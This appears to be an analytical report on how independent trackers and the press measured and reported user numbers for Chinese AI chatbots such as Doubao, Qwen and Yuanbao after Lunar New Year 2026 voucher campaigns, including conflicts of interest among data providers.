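The average time each user spent per day fell in all three apps as their user numbers rose, and Qwen's fell the most. Its users averaged 6.3 minutes a day before the campaign and 3 minutes a day in the week of New Year's Eve. Yuanbao's average over three weeks was about 6.5 minutes, 32% below its January level. Doubao's fell by only 15%, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7. Morgan Stanley concluded that Qwen's visitors were mostly there to redeem vouchers.

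Average time per user can fall without any existing user losing interest. If Qwen had about 36 million daily users in the week of New Year's Eve, they spent 108 million minutes a day in the app. Before the campaign, 7 million users at 6.3 minutes each spent about 44 million. If those original users kept spending the same amount of time, the other 29 million averaged just over two minutes each, perhaps long enough to order a drink.

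The short visits suggest that few of the newcomers used Qwen for the long conversations, writing or research that might bring them back once the drinks were no longer free. Short visits aren't necessarily a bad sign for a shopping assistant, though, since ordering quickly is part of its appeal.

### Monthly users after the vouchers ended

For the rest of the year, the main figures available are monthly. QuestMobile's estimates for three apps are:

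| App | March 2026 | Mid-year | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 345 million | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | 166 million | 167 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | not given | 130 million | 123 million |

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Qwen added 126 million users in the first quarter. If this is the growth in its monthly count, the app had about 40 million monthly users in December. The March total includes anyone who opened Qwen only to spend a voucher in the first three days of the month, so the mid-year figure is better evidence of whether users stayed. By then, months after Alibaba's vouchers ran out, about four times as many people were opening Qwen at least once a month as in December, though they weren't necessarily the same people who had come for the vouchers.

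Reports differ on whether the mid-year figures are for May or June. TechNode (2026) gave them alongside a total for May and added that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June. 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gave the same three numbers in an August ranking for the first half of the year. June is more likely, because QuestMobile had June data by mid-July and would have had little reason to use May's in August. Doubao's growth would also be very steady if the figures are for June: about 12 million a month from March to May, 14 million in June and 12 million a month until September. If they are for May, Doubao reached about 396 million users in June, which makes little difference here.

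Yuanbao was in the top four in March, according to Caixin Global. It was not among QuestMobile's top three at mid-year, so it had no more than 130 million monthly users then. Xsignal counted 79 million users in June, nearly 40% below the February high, which fits the early reports that Yuanbao kept the fewest of its holiday users.

### AICPB's later rankings

By AICPB's own count, Doubao's monthly users fell 1.81%, from about 336 million in April to 330 million in May. KrASIA's *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns* (2026) reported the April figure. Central News Agency's *China's AI App 'Doubao' Loses 6 Million Users After Announcing Paid Version* (2026) reported that Qwen gained more than 13 million users in May and reached 234 million. Li Bangzhu, AICPB's founder, called Doubao's fall a worrying signal and said Qwen was steadily eroding ByteDance's lead.

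Li blamed the fall on ByteDance's plans to charge. In early May, ByteDance listed two subscriptions on Apple's App Store, a standard plan at 68 yuan a month and a professional one at 500 yuan, according to Hong. But it had not yet charged anyone, and it later said everyday functions would stay free. The fall was less than 2%, so it could also be an error in the estimate. QuestMobile's count for Doubao rose by at least 23 million between March and May, and rose again in June.

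The two trackers disagree even more about Qwen. AICPB's May figure is 40% higher than QuestMobile's mid-year estimate, although its February peak for Qwen was less than half of QuestMobile's. AICPB may count more kinds of use in its monthly ranking than in its daily data, but none of these reports explains the reversal. If AICPB is right, Qwen kept growing long after the vouchers ended. QuestMobile's figures contradict Li's view that Qwen was catching up, because Doubao had 2.1 times as many monthly users as Qwen in March and 2.7 times as many in September.

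### How often people came back

Monthly counts include people who open an app only once, so they can't show whether people formed a daily habit. If each of Qwen's 158 million monthly users in September opened it on only one day, it would have averaged about 5.3 million daily users. That would be slightly fewer than in January, even though Qwen had roughly four times as many monthly users in September as in December.

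QuestMobile's counts of how often people open each app are more useful. *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives the figures for September. Doubao's monthly users opened it an average of 72 times, compared with 65.9 times for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Yuanbao and fewer than 20 for Qwen.

Qwen's users opened the app fewer than 20 times each, so it could have had at most about 105 million daily users, even if nobody opened it twice in a day. The real number was probably much lower. Doubao had 2.7 times as many monthly users as Qwen but more than nine times as many total uses. Many people who tried Qwen during the holiday may well have kept it for occasional errands, but AICPB's phrase "everyday use cases" describes Doubao better.

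The same data make Yuanbao look less of a failure. Its users opened it about twice as often as Qwen's users opened Qwen, so it would have needed only about 82 million monthly users in September to match Qwen's total use. Xsignal's count for June was close to that. Tencent lost most of the people it had paid to come, but those who stayed seem to have had a reason to use the app. DeepSeek had no comparable giveaway. Its users came back almost as often as Doubao's and spent slightly longer in the app over the month, 136.7 minutes compared with 132.5.

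Doubao's growth in monthly users also overstates how much its use grew. 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) reported that between June and September, uses per person fell by 6.1% and minutes per person by 7.8%. If the mid-year count of 382 million is for June, Doubao's monthly users grew by almost 10% over those months, but the total time people spent in it rose by only about 1%. Either the new users barely used the app or existing users were cutting back.

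In September, Doubao's 419 million users spent about 1.85 billion minutes a day in the app. If each daily user spent between 8.7 and 10.2 minutes, as in early 2026, Doubao had roughly 180 to 210 million daily users, in line with the 200 million that insiders reported. This estimate is more than twice QuestMobile's average for January, which suggests that far more people were using Doubao on an ordinary day than before the holiday.

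The Gala's share of that increase is unknown because no tracker has published figures that follow the people who first opened Doubao on New Year's Eve. Doubao's monthly user count grew by about 12 million a month between March and September, after the prize draw, so most of the later growth probably had other causes.

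## How the press, investors and companies use these estimates

### How the 100 million figure spread

Pan and Goh's Reuters report named AICPB.com, gave the date as 16 February and put Doubao at "over" 100 million daily users. Seven weeks later, in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, a Fortune overview of Chinese AI, Gordon (2026) gave Doubao "100 million daily active users over the Chinese New Year holiday". Gordon didn't name a source, give the exact date or say that the number exceeded 100 million.

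This wording presented a minimum as an exact number and applied a figure for New Year's Eve to the whole holiday. AICPB's data show Doubao losing users after New Year's Eve, but a reader could easily conclude that 100 million people opened it on each of the holiday's nine days. Reuters had made the mistake easier, because its opening sentence also referred to the holiday and gave the date only later.

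National Technology's *ByteDance’s Doubao tops Lunar New Year AI race* named AICPB and included the date, but reported that Doubao had overtaken its rivals from Alibaba and Tencent. AICPB's estimates already put Doubao ahead of both in early February.

Ruwitch's story for NPR, which Michigan Public also ran as *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), gave a figure of more than 144 million for the same event. A listener who heard this at the end of March and read Fortune in April might have thought that Doubao had lost 44 million users. The two numbers came from different trackers, but neither story cited a source for its Doubao number.

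News reports drop the attribution from insider figures in the same way. In TechNode's September headline, "reportedly" applies to ByteDance's staff cuts but not to Doubao's 200 million daily users, although LatePost was the source for both.

### Who came second, and by what measure

Trackers agreed that Doubao had the most users, so the choice of tracker mainly affected what the press wrote about Qwen and Yuanbao. Pan and Goh, using AICPB's data, wrote that Qwen had the lowest peak of the three "despite" the 3 billion yuan Alibaba spent. A February article on the portal Sina, using QuestMobile's data, described Doubao and Qwen as the market's two leaders. AICPB's daily figures would have put Yuanbao in Qwen's place.

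However, AICPB's monthly ranking agreed with Sina. On 3 March, six days after AICPB published its holiday data, Yicai (2026) reported that AICPB ranked Qwen third in the world by monthly users, behind ChatGPT and Doubao, and first in growth, at 552%. An English version of the report gives Qwen 2.03 billion users, which is more than the population of China. The correct number must be 203 million, which fits the roughly 221 million that AICPB's later figures imply for April.

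AICPB's data could support a story about Qwen coming last or one about Qwen coming third in the world, and both could be accurate. Qwen could have had 203 million users over the month even if no more than 30 million people opened it on any one day, as long as users opened it on an average of no more than about four days each.

The order of the three apps also depends on what is being compared:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
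|---|---|---|---|
| Peak daily users, AICPB | Doubao | Yuanbao | Qwen |
| Peak daily users, QuestMobile | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
| Growth in daily users to the peak, AICPB | Doubao | Qwen | Yuanbao |
| Growth in daily users to the peak, QuestMobile | Qwen | Yuanbao | Doubao |
| Time per user, QuestMobile | Doubao | Yuanbao | Qwen |
| Retention, Morgan Stanley | Qwen | Doubao | Yuanbao |
| App Store position on 17 February | Yuanbao | Doubao | Qwen |

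The table ranks the three apps in five of the six possible orders. If Qwen's baseline in QuestMobile's data was 17 million rather than 7.07 million, Yuanbao grew fastest, followed by Qwen and Doubao, which is the sixth order. AICPB's growth order is also uncertain. If Qwen started below 7.5 million, it more than quadrupled and may have grown faster than Doubao.

The App Store positions, which reflect downloads rather than daily use, come from an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026). The summary put a fourth app, Ant Group's health assistant Afu, above all three. Diandian Data counted more than 9.6 million downloads of Afu over the holiday.

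### Why outside estimates fill a gap

ByteDance is private, so it doesn't publish the regular accounts that a listed company must. As Gordon noted, it also faces less pressure from shareholders to show a profit. It can announce user numbers only when it wants to, as it did for Doubao Work in November.

Alibaba and Tencent are publicly listed, but their accounts give more information about spending than about chatbot users. Gordon reported that Alibaba's capital expenditure reached 123 billion yuan in 2025 and contributed to a 66% fall in net income. Even if the Qwen vouchers totalled 5 billion yuan, they would equal only about 4% of that capital expenditure. Investors have good reason to ask whether people are using what Alibaba has built, but they can't tell from its spending figures.

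The user numbers that companies publish are hard to compare with each other or with a tracker's. 陳, writing for the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reported Alibaba's announcement in December 2025 that Qwen had passed 30 million monthly users across its phone app, website and desktop program. AICPB had counted 18.34 million monthly users of the app in November. Alibaba's count covered more platforms and ran into December, when the app was still growing quickly, so the gap isn't evidence that either count was wrong.

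Investors may react quickly to such numbers. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose nearly 6% at one point on 24 November 2025, after news that Qwen had passed 10 million downloads in a week. 每日经济新闻 suggested that the news might have caused the rise. One day's trading can't establish that, but the possibility gives investors a reason to want estimates before a company announces its own figures.

### How analysts judged the spending

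Morgan Stanley compared the companies' holiday spending with QuestMobile's data on user numbers, time per user and retention. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank concluded that only Doubao and Qwen could keep users. It treated the peaks as weak evidence of success, because spending can attract people for a day without making them regular users. This comparison is a better test of success than the peak alone, which was Reuters' basis for the word "winning".

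The bank's comparison still depends on uncertain costs. Diandian Data cited another research firm, DataEye, which put spending at 1 billion yuan for Yuanbao, 1.5 to 2 billion for Doubao and 6 billion for Qwen. Diandian said the three together had spent more than 10 billion yuan, but DataEye's figures add up to at most 9 billion.

Estimates of both the cost of Qwen's campaign and its gain in users differ, so the cost per added user is especially uncertain. Dividing Alibaba's announced budget of 3 billion yuan by QuestMobile's larger estimate of the gain gives about 45 yuan per additional daily user. Dividing DataEye's figure of 6 billion yuan by AICPB's smaller estimate gives almost 300 yuan. An analyst could defend either calculation and reach opposite conclusions about whether the campaign was good value.

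Advertising before the holiday also complicates the comparison. KrASIA reported an estimate by AppGrowing, which tracks advertising, that spending on ads for Yuanbao had reached nearly 6 billion yuan by July 2025. If that is a cumulative total, it is about six times what Tencent gave away in red packets, and Yuanbao's users cost much more to acquire than the holiday budget suggests. Tencent may have spent less cash than the estimate if many of the ads ran in its own apps.

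Morgan Stanley's treatment of Baidu may also be unfair. Wallstreetcn reported that Ernie peaked at only 826,000 daily users, despite a promotion budget of 500 million yuan. But that count covers only the separate Ernie app, and Baidu also ran the promotion in its main search app.

The bank also thought that Qwen had better prospects of making money because people had placed so many orders through it. Flight orders rose 540% from the previous month, hotel orders 161% and tourist attraction orders 2,429%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, and people travel more over the New Year. Alibaba was also paying for part of each order that used a voucher, so the orders show that people would shop through a chatbot at a discount, but not how many would do so at full price.

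John Choi, an analyst at the Japanese brokerage Daiwa, was more cautious. In a note quoted by Nikkei Asia, Choi said that retention would be the main thing to watch after the brief rise in downloads, and that it would depend partly on the strength of a company's wider internet services and the performance of its models. This caution was sensible in late February, when nobody had data from after the vouchers ended.

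Later data can have the same problem if the period includes the campaign. Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, used QuestMobile's figures to show that Qwen grew fastest between January and March 2026, and took this as a sign that market positions could still shift quickly. But Alibaba's vouchers probably caused much of that growth, and Qwen's monthly count had fallen slightly by September.

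### Growth rankings as publicity

A ranking by percentage growth can make a small app look like a market leader. The headline of Pandaily's *Global AI App Growth Ranking Released* (2025), published in December, put Qwen in the "No. 1 Spot Worldwide". The ranking was AICPB's list of the fastest-growing AI apps, which showed that Qwen's monthly users had risen by 149% in November.

Benzinga's *Alibaba's New AI App Qwen Becomes One Of Fastest-Growing Globally* also reported that Qwen ranked 24th by size. The 149% increase took it from about 7.4 million monthly users to 18.34 million, a gain of 11 million. According to Chow, QuestMobile counted 157 million monthly users for Doubao in August. Doubao would have needed another 234 million users in a single month to grow by 149% from that level.

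Benzinga, a financial news service, said Qwen's growth had renewed confidence in Alibaba's AI, cloud and shopping businesses. It took AICPB's figures, including a favourable number about Alibaba, from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

Reports can also combine a company's figure with a tracker's. In November 2025, Ant Group announced that its health app AQ had passed 10 million monthly users. GMT8 Press (2025) reported this alongside QuestMobile's estimate that AQ was growing at a compound rate of 83.4% a month, compared with an industry average of 13.5%. At that rate, an app would grow from 1.6 million users to 10 million in about three months. The rate was high partly because AQ was so new. GMT8 Press also ranked AQ fifth among AI-native apps with more than 10 million monthly users, but didn't say whether QuestMobile's own count put AQ above that threshold.

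Trackers benefit from press coverage too. MoonFox reposted Nikkei Asia's article on its own website, where potential customers can see a major newspaper relying on its data.

### Who pays the trackers

QuestMobile's *Company Profile* names Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that use its data, along with Apple, Meta and leading investment institutions. An older *Company Profile* named Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. QuestMobile therefore ranks the chatbots of companies that it says use its services.

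This creates a conflict of interest, since a large customer might press for a better ranking. But it also gives QuestMobile reasons to be accurate. ByteDance can check QuestMobile's estimate for Doubao against its own records, and if the estimate were far off, it would have little reason to trust QuestMobile's figures for Qwen. Favouring one customer would also make the data less useful to that customer's competitors, who are customers too.

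Trackers have a further incentive to find dramatic growth. In April 2025, QuestMobile launched an AI version of its "Dark Horse" product, which it promises will identify "high-potential players". Customers would have less use for such a product if the rankings hardly changed. This may help explain why growth rankings are so common, though it doesn't mean that QuestMobile exaggerates growth.

The best-documented case of misconduct by an app tracker is that of App Annie, in the United States. It sold estimates of apps' downloads, use and revenue, which it made with the help of confidential figures from many companies. It promised to combine these figures and remove companies' names before using them in its model. According to the SEC (2021), the American financial regulator, App Annie broke that promise from late 2014 to mid-2018 by using individual companies' real figures to adjust its estimates,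 which made them more valuable to trading firms. The SEC said App Annie also suggested ways to trade on the estimates before companies announced their earnings.

App Annie agreed to pay $10 million. Its co-founder Bertrand Schmitt agreed to pay $300,000 and accepted a three-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Both did so without admitting or denying the findings.

App Annie's customers wanted estimates close to the truth, and the company cheated to provide them, so the case doesn't support the idea that trackers inflate the numbers of companies they favour. It shows that an estimate can match a company's real figure because the tracker has seen that figure, even when the tracker says the estimate comes from a model.

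There is no documented case of this kind involving AICPB or QuestMobile. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are not known to have publicly disputed the February rankings, and AICPB is not known to have corrected its figures. Companies that use QuestMobile's data could have objected privately, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence that they thought the numbers were right.

### What trackers can show that companies can't

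An outside tracker can apply one method to many companies' apps and so produce rankings that nobody could compile from company announcements. According to 凤凰网, Doubao was 16th among all apps in China in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026. WeChat came first with 1.154 billion monthly users, three times as many as Doubao, and Douyin came second with 1.029 billion.

The same list allows a rough check of QuestMobile's accuracy. It puts Baidu's main app at 640 million monthly users, 6% fewer than the 679 million that Baidu reported for December 2025. Baidu counts devices and the periods differ, so the two figures are about as close as one could expect. This is good evidence that QuestMobile can estimate the monthly audience of a large, established app, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate a chatbot's audience on the night of a television show.

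A comparison between apps can be unfair even when it uses the same method for each, because the method may miss more of one app's users than another's. AICPB's method seems to have done this in February.

Trackers also report declines in users. AICPB said that all three chatbots lost users after New Year's Eve, which their owners had no reason to announce. In August 2025, QuestMobile's data showed DeepSeek's monthly users falling 4% to 143 million.

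According to Chow, QuestMobile also estimated that almost 40% of the users who left DeepSeek in May switched to Doubao. ByteDance's records could show how many people started using Doubao that month, but not how many stopped using DeepSeek.
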